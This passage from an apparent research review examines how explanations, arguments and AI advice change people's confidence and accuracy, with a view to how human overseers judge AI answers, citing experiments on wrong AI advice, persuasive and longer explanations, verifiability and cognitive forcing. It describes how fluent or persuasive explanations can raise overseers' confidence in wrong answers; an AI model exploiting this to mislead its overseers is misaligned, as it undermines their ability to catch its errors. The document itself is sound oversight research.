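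The effect on opinions has not replicated well. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists two attempts and classes both as failures. In the first, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third with 343. People again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their opinions did not become significantly more moderate. Walker and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*. The original difference in extremity between people who explained a policy and people who listed reasons was only just statistically significant and came from 112 people. The replications are better evidence, and they suggest that explaining a policy lowers people's sense of understanding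 it without changing their opinion of it much.

### Making a case for one answer

Explaining can also raise confidence. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that something was true after explaining why it might be, or imagining that it was. Koehler proposes that people do these tasks by temporarily assuming the claim is true and judging how well it fits the evidence. This assumption changes how they see the problem, weigh the evidence and look for information, which puts alternative answers at a disadvantage. On this account, any task that makes people treat a claim as true should raise their confidence in it, and reading someone else's case for the claim could plausibly do so too.

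In Markman and Hirt's *Social Prediction and the "Allegiance Bias"*, people read about an upcoming American college football game between Notre Dame and Miami, then explained why one of the teams might win. Those who supported neither team shifted towards the team whose win they had been told to explain. Fans favoured their own team even after explaining a win by the other. One-sided explaining therefore seems to have most influence on people who don't yet have a view, as is true of many overseers who cannot check an answer.

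Talking to other people can have the same effect. In *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, Heath and Gonzalez (1995) had people discuss a decision with others and then make the final choice alone. Two of the studies used predictions about sports. Discussion made people more confident, but their predictions were no more accurate. It also did not improve their calibration or their resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures whether people are more confident when they are right.

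Heath and Gonzalez found little evidence that people learn from discussing dilemmas about whether to take a risk, which psychologists had long used to study how groups drift towards extremes. People who hear good arguments against their choice should change it or at least become less sure, but even those whose partners all disagreed with them often did neither. Heath and Gonzalez concluded that people mostly use discussion to justify what they already think, since having to explain a choice to others makes it feel better founded. In a third study, people became more confident after building a case for their position without any discussion. Heath and Gonzalez called this test preliminary, but it suggests that the other person may add little to the gain in confidence.

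Confidence gained in this way can make people less accurate by making them less open to advice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* reports on research by Minson in which people who had made estimates in pairs gave too little weight to outside input. They would have been significantly more accurate if they had yielded to it.

### Considering the opposite

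If treating a claim as true raises confidence in it, treating its opposite as true might lower it. Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984), in *Considering the opposite a corrective strategy for social judgement*, had already tried this in two experiments with 150 participants. One was about how people judge new evidence on social issues, where they tend to favour studies that support their side. The other was about how people test an impression of someone's personality, where they tend to look for confirmation. Some participants were told to consider the opposite, and others got materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both approaches corrected the bias better than telling people to be fair and unbiased.

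The method works on experts too. People's estimates tend to shift towards a number they saw beforehand, called an anchor. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less affected by an anchor when they listed arguments against it.

However, reducing bias does not always improve accuracy. Arguing against an anchor helps when the number is misleading, but could push people away from a good estimate when the number is accurate. Like an opponent's rebuttals in a debate, an overseer's own objections help only if they cast doubt on wrong answers more often than right ones.

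### Groups that find the right answer

Some groups do much better than their members do alone. In the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, 10% to 20% of people get the right answer alone, but Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 70% to 80% did after discussing it in small groups. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier asked whether such groups follow the best argument or the most confident member.

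The first experiment involved no group discussion. Instead, 42 students in Paris each solved three short arithmetic puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. After each puzzle, the student read a printed version of an argument that an earlier participant had given aloud, and could then change their answer. Students couldn't hear the earlier participant's tone of voice, and the arguments contained no phrases such as "it's obvious".

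The second experiment used a puzzle in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it is impossible to tell, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. Trouche and colleagues counted a "yes" as right only if the person could justify it.

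| Experiment | Started wrong and switched to the right answer | Started right and switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 18 of 40 cases | 0 of 35 cases |
| Marriage puzzle | 65 of 166 people | 0 of 19 people |
| Marriage puzzle, arguments for both answers | 21 of 50 people | 0 of 5 people |
| Marriage puzzle, randomly chosen arguments | 41 of 83 people | 0 of 20 people |

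After a single argument, participants corrected 39% to 49% of the wrong answers and changed none of the right answers to wrong ones. In the marriage puzzle, 62 of the 65 people who switched to the right answer could explain why it was right, so they had not simply deferred to another participant.

The argument's wording might have persuaded people regardless of its logic. To check this, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. The right answer is now that it is impossible to tell, so the old argument for "yes" no longer works. When people saw the same arguments as before, only one of the 26 who had started with the right answer abandoned it. People were therefore responding to the argument's logic and not just its wording.

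Confidence was a poor guide by comparison. People who got the marriage puzzle wrong were on average 75% confident, compared with 85% for those who got it right. Among those who got it wrong, the most confident were as ready to change their minds as the least confident.

Trouche and colleagues then had 98 students in Switzerland try the marriage puzzle alone before discussing it in groups of three to five. Of the 87 students in the analysis, 22% were right alone and 63% after discussion. All 11 groups in which someone had started with the right answer adopted it, including four in which that person was not the most confident. Afterwards, 39% got both of two new puzzles of the same kind right while working alone, so some had learned the method. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to such a problem also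 spread through larger groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

These are the best results for argument in this literature, but the conditions were favourable. The people who started with the right answer, who were few in the marriage puzzle, had worked it out and were hard to mislead. Those who argued for wrong answers had made honest mistakes and were not practised at defending false answers. According to *Reasoning and Argumentation* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, group discussion seems to work best when members share a goal but disagree. A debater assigned to defend a false answer does not share the judge's goal.

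### When discussion spreads mistakes

Argument helps people solve the bat-and-ball puzzle, which most get wrong at first, but discussion makes people less accurate on other questions that most get wrong. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) put people into imaginary pairs who never met and took the more confident member's answer. This worked well on questions that most people get right. But confidence depended on how widely others shared an answer rather than on whether it was correct, so on questions that most people get wrong, the more confident member was usually the wrong one to follow.

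Koriat (2015) compared imaginary pairs with real discussion, using a perceptual task and general-knowledge questions. Taking the more confident member's answer was more accurate than the better member alone on questions that most people get right, but less accurate than the worse member alone on questions that most people get wrong. Discussion strengthened both effects, possibly because people exchanged arguments as well as signs of confidence.

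The likely difference is whether anyone can demonstrate the right answer. If the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, anybody can check that the prices add up to $1.10 and differ by $1. If two people disagree about whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and neither can look it up, the one who is right has no similar way to prove it. They can say that they remember it or give plausible reasons, but the other person can plausibly argue for Sydney because of its size. The same applies to the sports predictions that Heath and Gonzalez used, since nobody can prove who will win before the match.

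Groups don't always adopt the right answer, even when a member can demonstrate it. Trouche and colleagues repeated their group experiment with 151 French ten-year-olds and three arithmetic problems. On two of the problems, 14 of the 15 groups in which someone already had the right answer adopted it. On the third, about a stamp collector's trades, only 8 of 13 did. The children who solved that problem had good reasons, which amounted to adding and subtracting the sums in order, but their groups often followed confident classmates instead. Trouche and colleagues suggest that some children found it hard to contradict these classmates. Adults can also follow a confident partner who is wrong. In Zarnoth and Sniezek's (1997) earlier study of easy mathematics problems, the more confident member of a pair was wrong in 12 cases, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

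Whether an answer can be demonstrated also depends on the listener. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave schoolchildren a physics problem that required distinguishing ordinary speed from angular speed, and the children gave more wrong answers after discussing it. Trouche and colleagues argue that the children lacked the necessary concepts, so the arguments for the wrong answer may have been more sensible given what they knew. An overseer who lacks an expert's concepts could be in the same position, even when the expert could easily prove the point to a colleague.

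### Doubting the explanation but not the answer

Explaining lowered people's ratings in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments and raised them in those that Koehler reviewed, so explaining alone cannot account for both results. The tasks differ in how easily a gap can stay hidden. Someone explaining how a lock works has to get from the key to the bolt and notices when a step is missing, but someone explaining why Notre Dame will win can use whatever reasons come to mind, and the task does not show them what they left out. Reading or watching a finished explanation may also hide gaps, because the author has already supplied the steps. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners who have just had something explained to them seem especially prone to overestimate how much they understand.

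This suggests that working out a mechanism exposes gaps in people's understanding, while rehearsing or hearing one side hides them. But an experiment in Fisher and Keil's *The Illusion of Argument Justification* does not fit this pattern. People rated how well they could justify their positions on 20 controversial topics, such as capital punishment and marijuana legalization. They then wrote the best argument they could for their own side on four of the topics and rated themselves again. If rehearsing one side hides gaps, the ratings should have held steady or risen, but they fell from 4.40 to 3.72 on a seven-point scale among the 95 people in the analysis.

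People still rated their own arguments too generously. Writers gave a set of these arguments an average of 4.03, while independent readers gave them 3.31. People who cared more about a topic rated their own arguments more highly, but how much they cared was not significantly related to the readers' ratings. In a later study, having people explicitly consider counterarguments removed the effect of caring on their first ratings.

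Fisher and Keil's result makes more sense if we separate confidence in arguing for a position from confidence that the position is right. Their participants rated only the first. A person can find the case against capital punishment harder to write than expected and remain just as opposed to the death penalty. In the other experiments too, people were mostly judging their own understanding or ability to argue when ratings fell, whereas they were judging whether a claim was true or a decision was right when confidence rose. Some of the apparent contradiction may therefore come from what researchers asked.

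The failed replications of the policy experiments support this reading, because the same people rated their understanding of a policy and gave their opinion of it. Explaining the policy lowered their ratings of their understanding but barely changed their opinions. Similarly, an overseer who tries and fails to explain an AI's answer may feel less expert but still accept the answer.

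## Experiments with AI advice and one-way explanations

An overseer who asks an AI gets an answer, often with fluent reasons, without doing the work that can expose gaps in understanding. The answer alone can change what people decide and how confident they feel. Experimenters who want to measure the effect of the reasons therefore have to compare people who got the answer and the reasons with people who got only the answer, not with people who worked alone.

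### The answer alone

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see answers from the AI model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, and the model's answers were almost always wrong. For example, when asked what Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, it gave a confident two-sentence answer about a 2007 Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo.

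In Study 1b, people without AI answered "I don't know" or left the answer blank 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask for the model's answer, which was always wrong. Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%.

The confidence figures are easier to interpret here than in experiments with two-way choices because the questions were open-ended, so someone with no idea could sensibly report 0. Only a small part of the rise in confidence could come from people who would otherwise have answered "I don't know", presumably with little confidence. Even if every such answer in the group without AI came with a confidence of 0, average confidence in the remaining answers would have been only about 36, some 40 points lower than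 with AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues then tested whether money would make people more careful. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, the researchers reminded them of these payoffs before every question. They also removed the confidence ratings, because asking for them might have encouraged guessing. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

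| | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment helped people with AI get five to seven more answers right in every hundred, but they still did little more than half as well as people without AI. In Study 3, paid participants asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. Paid participants with AI were still much too willing to answer. At the rates in the table, they lost about 6 cents per question in Study 3, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question. Paid participants without AI lost about half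 a cent per question.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity, because people can use it when they have a reason to. That is plausible, but payment would also encourage people to look up the answers elsewhere, and the researchers did not record whether anyone did.

### What deliberately wrong advice can show

When an AI is usually right, following it is often sensible, so high agreement is weak evidence of whether people are thinking. Wrong advice partly removes this ambiguity. It also shows that the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge, because people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Some of them must therefore have given wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone.

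But an experiment in which nearly all the advice is wrong can measure only how often people accept wrong advice, not how well they tell right advice from wrong. The fall in accuracy also depends on the researchers' choice of questions. If the AI had usually been right, the same behaviour would have raised accuracy, and much of the added confidence would have been justified.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been delegating sensibly because the AI was unreliable, but the participants did not know that. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the question about Monica's car but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to such models could reasonably expect help with a question about a film. The experiments show that people failed to notice bad advice, which is worrying in an overseer,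 but they do not show that asking for advice was foolish. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers become as rare when the AI is usually right.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". They ran three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people took an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI was right, and people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

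This looks quite different from what Trouche and colleagues found with the same kind of puzzle, where nobody who started with the right answer gave it up after reading an argument. Those participants had all answered the puzzle before they saw what anyone else thought, whereas someone who can ask an AI may never form an answer of their own to defend. The word "surrender" slightly overstates the results, though, because a person who accepts a wrong answer may have barely looked at it, or may have checked it and missed the mistake.

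### Advice that contradicts a first answer

AI advice without an explanation does not always raise people's confidence when they must answer first. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 master's students work out the missing panel in abstract visual patterns. The students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's answer and could revise both their answer and their rating. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their average confidence barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61.

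The students had also learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they had reason both to take it seriously and to doubt it. More importantly, Cohen and colleagues' analysis of when students changed their minds covers 206 puzzles on which the student and the AI had given different answers, and disagreement is a reason to feel less sure. In the film experiments, by contrast, many people had no answer in mind until the AI gave them one.

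The students also switched to the AI's answer less often when they were more confident in their first answer. They switched in 82% of cases when their confidence had been at its lowest and 36% when it had been at its highest. Sticking with a confident answer helps only if people are more confident when they are right, because otherwise it just makes confident mistakes harder to correct.

An AI's tone may also affect people's confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence the AI expressed. Those who had worked with a confident AI remained more confident after it was gone. Koch also describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used a language model to answer reasoning questions like those in the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They scored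 about 3 points above a normal baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People can therefore perform better with AI and still be overconfident, although they often overestimate their scores without AI too.

### Explanations and confidence

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that AI help improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's prediction had no further effect. Many of the explanations in this older research were lists or charts of the features that had influenced a prediction, whereas a language model can write a fluent argument for its answer.

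Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment had a third stage that separated the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. After revising their answers once, the students saw either a written explanation from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that had most influenced a different AI, and could then revise again. Average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%, which was not a statistically significant change. The students' accuracy stayed at 34% when the AI was wrong and fell from 65% to 62% when it was right.

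This is the clearest case in which an explanation raised confidence without improving accuracy, but it involved only 27 students, and their confidence rose by only a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. The explanation also always came last, and no group looked at the puzzle a third time without one, so the extra look alone may have made people more confident.

Longer explanations seem to raise confidence as well. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, a preprint later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge whether a language model's answer is right. According to Koch's summary of their experiments, which had 301 participants, longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In UC Irvine's account of the research (2025),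 Steyvers calls the mismatch between what a model knows and what people think it knows a "calibration gap", and treats people's difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones as a separate problem.

People may take length as a sign of expertise, as Koch suggests, or the mere presence of text may reassure them. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as judges to compare real explanations with placebo text, and concluded that the presence of text raised confidence more than its content did. The result isn't evidence about human overseers, but it suggests an experiment worth running with people.

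### Why some experiments found no effect on confidence

Two other experiments from 2026 measured different things, so their results only seem to contradict these. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o. One group saw nothing more, while the others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers found no evidence that the explanations changed what they called confidence calibration.

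They used "calibration" to mean how strongly confidence was related to accuracy, which is closer to metacognitive sensitivity than to calibration in the usual sense. If an explanation made everyone one point surer on the seven-point scale, whether they were right or wrong, this relationship would stay the same. The experiment therefore does not rule out a general rise in confidence like the one Cohen and colleagues found. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, which few overseers do, and this may have limited their confidence.

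Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, measured people's level of confidence and found no effect of explanations on it. They had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which it had judged wrongly. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents. Some people also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain.

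Participants in this experiment chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research" and rated their confidence in that choice, rather than deciding whether a claim was true. A high rating could therefore mean that someone was confident a claim needed more research. An explanation might raise some readers' confidence in the AI's verdict and convince others to keep looking, without changing the average rating. Participants' confidence may also have depended more on the documents than on anything the AI wrote about them.

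These experiments therefore leave the effect on confidence less settled than any one of them might suggest. The evidence for a rise comes from asking the same people repeatedly and from varying the length of explanations. The null results come from two comparisons between separate groups. One measured the link between confidence and accuracy, and the other measured a choice that included an easy way out.

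### More agreement without better discrimination

Marusich and colleagues found that people followed GPT-4o's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. This is a little surprising because the model was right in roughly 70% of cases, so people should have become more accurate if agreement rose equally for correct and incorrect predictions.

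An exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests that accuracy did not clearly improve because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. If an AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy stays level only when people's rate of accepting its wrong answers rises 2.3 times as much as their rate of accepting its right ones. The increase in agreement may also have been too small to produce a detectable gain. Because the analysis was exploratory, it is weak evidence that explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but there is no sign that explanations made them better at it.

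Agreement with the AI seemed to taper off with the most persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found their exaggerated language unconvincing. The researchers had expected agreement to rise and accuracy to fall as explanations became more persuasive. The most persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide. About 24% of the people who read them were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30% of those who saw only its prediction, but this difference was not statistically significant.

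In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. They saw each car's photographs and specifications, along with a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the cars. Some also saw a written explanation, and some saw two further verdicts from the same model, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications.

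People who got only the overall verdict accepted 67.8% of the AI's right answers and 56.2% of its wrong ones. Those who got the separate verdicts with explanations accepted 77.4% and 64.6%, and they were also more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%). But they were barely better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, since the gap between the two acceptance rates was 12.8 points, against 11.6 for the first group. The extra information mainly made people agree more with an AI that happened to be more accurate than they were. Participants in every condition would have done better still by always accepting the AI's verdict, because about two-thirds of their decisions to override it were mistakes.

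People were more likely to accept the AI's overall verdict when they saw that its photo verdict and specification verdict matched. A match gave no information about whether the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two matched. Showing matching verdicts raised acceptance of right answers from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong answers from 62.5% to 75.0%. Showing conflicting verdicts made almost no difference.

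People may have treated the two verdicts as independent opinions, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes. They also got no feedback that could have shown them that agreement between the verdicts was not a sign of accuracy in this experiment. Outside the experiment, disagreement may well be a useful warning, but the experiment does not show whether people would learn to use it in that case.

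### Explanations that people can check

In one experiment, explanations did help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people ten LSAT logical reasoning questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, choosing the questions so that six answers were right. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read the explanations scored 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%.

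The gain came from people both accepting more of the AI's correct answers and correcting more of its errors. With explanations, people chose the AI's answer on 89.2% of the questions it got right, up from 62.5%. On the questions it got wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%. An overseer needs to do both, but people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

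Cohen and colleagues also compared types of advice in a second experiment, which used visual puzzles. The AI was again right on six of ten items, but explanations had no detectable advantage over answers alone. People who read a language model's explanation chose the AI's answer on 84.2% of the puzzles it got right, but found the right answer on only 16.2% of those it got wrong. The AI's overall accuracy was the same in both experiments, so it cannot explain why their results differed.

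| Experiment | Share of AI answers that were right | What explanations did to decisions | What they did to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles in three stages | About half of those that differed from the student's | No detected change in accuracy | Rose slightly |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT questions | 60% | Accuracy rose by 24 points | Not among the ratings compared |
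| Marusich and colleagues, incomes and grades | Roughly 70% | More agreement, no detected change in accuracy | No detected change in its link with accuracy |
| Warren and colleagues, factual claims | 50% | No detected change in use of the AI's verdicts | No detected change |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, car prices | 75% | Accuracy rose by about 3 points through more agreement | Measured only after the whole task |

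This is probably because a reader can check a written argument about an LSAT question against the question itself. If the AI misreads a premise, its explanation may show where. A reader can check an explanation of the bat-and-ball puzzle in the same way. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the explanation back into shapes. An explanation of a car's price can describe the mileage and the paintwork, but it can't prove that the price is fair. *In Search of Verifiability* argues more generally that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer.

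Still, the LSAT experiment is only suggestive. Each group had 20 people, and their success in catching errors was measured on explanations of only four wrong answers. Those explanations may have been unusually easy to see through. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one of them may be a copying mistake. Expert explanations taken from Bansal and colleagues' earlier study raised accuracy only to 55.5%, so being able to check an explanation was not enough. Cohen and colleagues point out that the LSAT and puzzle experiments differed in AI model, kind of explanation and task, so they cannot say which difference mattered.

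Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment suggests that access to evidence can help people whether or not they also see an explanation. Participants used the AI's verdict on 73% of the claims it had judged correctly and 36% of those it had judged wrongly. This gap was between 37 and 39 points in all three groups, one without explanations and two with them. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every evidence document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two. The explanations seem to have saved people some reading without making them accept more wrong verdicts. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

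We can't tell whether the documents caused this discrimination, because every group had them. People could also see the AI's stated certainty and used its verdict more often when that certainty was high. In early trials, people with unlimited time to read the evidence tended to ignore the AI, so the researchers added a five-minute limit and asked people whether they would use the AI's verdict instead of whether the claim was true. In earlier studies that put the evidence behind links to other websites, only 10% to 28% of people followed the links, so overseers may need the evidence in front of them for it to help much.

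Explanations might also help by showing when an AI is unsure. UC Irvine reports that when Steyvers and colleagues adjusted a model's explanations, people were better at judging its uncertainty and telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This approach depends on the model being less certain when it is wrong. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers, and people who saw its probabilities scored 47.0%, slightly below people who saw only its answers.

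## Experiments that make people check before they agree

If people cannot check an explanation, they have to take the AI's word for it. Researchers have tried to design explanations that people can check, or at least to make people think before accepting an answer. These designs can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but they can also just make people warier. Warier people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so a fall in overreliance does not by itself show better judgment.

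### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people may accept wrong answers because they weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. On this account, explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier studies because checking them was about as much work as doing the task alone. For example, someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of the AI's estimates for each ingredient.

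A simple formula captures the idea. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *q*, a right answer is worth *V* to the overseer, and checking costs *c* and always reveals the right answer. Checking is then worthwhile when

$$c < qV.$$

In these experiments the AI was wrong 20% of the time. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking gains 10 cents on average, which is worth about 30 seconds of participants' time at their basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes. If a right answer earns 1 cent, checking is worth less than a second. By the same calculation, people have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If it were wrong only 1% of the time, even the 50-cent reward would justify only a second and a half of checking.

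Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits could be reached from the start, and a simulated AI suggested one. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze or written directions such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50.

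| Change | Acceptance of wrong answers | Estimated size of change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, suggestion only | Rose | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Drawn path added, easy maze | No clear change | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Drawn path added, medium maze | No clear change | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Drawn path added, hard maze | Fell | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Drawn path instead of written directions, medium maze | Fell | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
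| Drawn path instead of written directions, hard maze | Fell | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 50 cents per right answer instead of 1 cent, hard maze | Fell | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The estimates show the direction and relative size of each change, but they come from a statistical model and are not percentage points. The researchers had predicted that a drawn path would also help with medium mazes. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough for the path to help, though the interval is also consistent with a modest benefit.

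People given written directions accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the suggestion, even though the directions contained the same information as the drawn path. Information that takes a lot of work to use may therefore be little better than none. In a small follow-up, the part of the path beyond the wall appeared in blue, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

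It is less clear that people were making what Vasconcelos and colleagues call a strategic choice. A blue line is hard to miss, so people might notice the error without deciding to check. The experiment with different rewards is better evidence of a choice, because the mazes and explanations were equally difficult at both rates of pay. In another experiment, people gave up more of their reward for a drawn path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a drawn path than for written directions.

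The drawn path also seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in hard mazes, since overall accuracy rose. The AI was right on 80% of the mazes, so any loss of accuracy on those must have been less than a quarter of the gain on the other 20%. But the conditions were ideal, because every wrong answer came with a visible error and every right answer with a valid path. Ordinary AI explanations don't guarantee either.

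### Explanations that prove the answer

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. A path through a maze, for example, may be hard to find but is quick to check, like a solution to an NP problem. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI's verdict on a film review shows something about how the AI reached the verdict, but it isn't enough to verify it, because a review that is negative overall can still contain real praise. An AI can also give a poor reason for a right answer, which can lead someone to reject the answer by mistake.

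On this view, an explanation is useful to an overseer if the overseer can check it, even if it doesn't describe how the AI actually reached its answer. A checkable proof that the AI constructs afterwards is just as useful, and even a fully accurate account of the AI's calculations may be useless if nobody can follow it.

Even an inaccurate AI can help people who are able to verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, helped by an AI with 10% accuracy. If the AI's explanations let the person recognise every correct suggestion, the person can accept those and work out the rest alone. Their accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, which is higher than either achieves alone.

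Fok and Weld also compiled 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanations did not let people verify the answer. None of these 24 gave clear evidence that explanations helped people and AI together do better than either alone, though three were ambiguous. In the other five, people and AI together did do better. However, Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves, when the results were already known. They also classed explanations for logical reasoning questions as unverifiable, whereas Cohen and colleagues later found a large benefit from explanations of LSAT questions. Whether people can verify an answer may depend on the particular explanation and reader as well as the kind of task.

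Some explanations can prove that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. In a maze, a valid path proves that an exit is reachable, but a path that goes through a wall does not prove that the exit is unreachable. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the AI's chosen exit does not prove that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit, because they could then compare the paths. This suggests a reason to give overseers a case for each possible answer, provided they can check the cases as they can check paths.

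A person who accepts a wrong answer has not necessarily used poor judgment. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge a person's strategy by what that person could have known beforehand. However, a person who always follows the more accurate party will never do better than that party. To do better, they need some way to recognise its mistakes.

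### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts people's quick judgments at the moment of decision, as a checklist or a diagnostic "time-out" does in medicine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

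In the two comparison designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these designs added a note about the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it and then decide whether to change their mind.

| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
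|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

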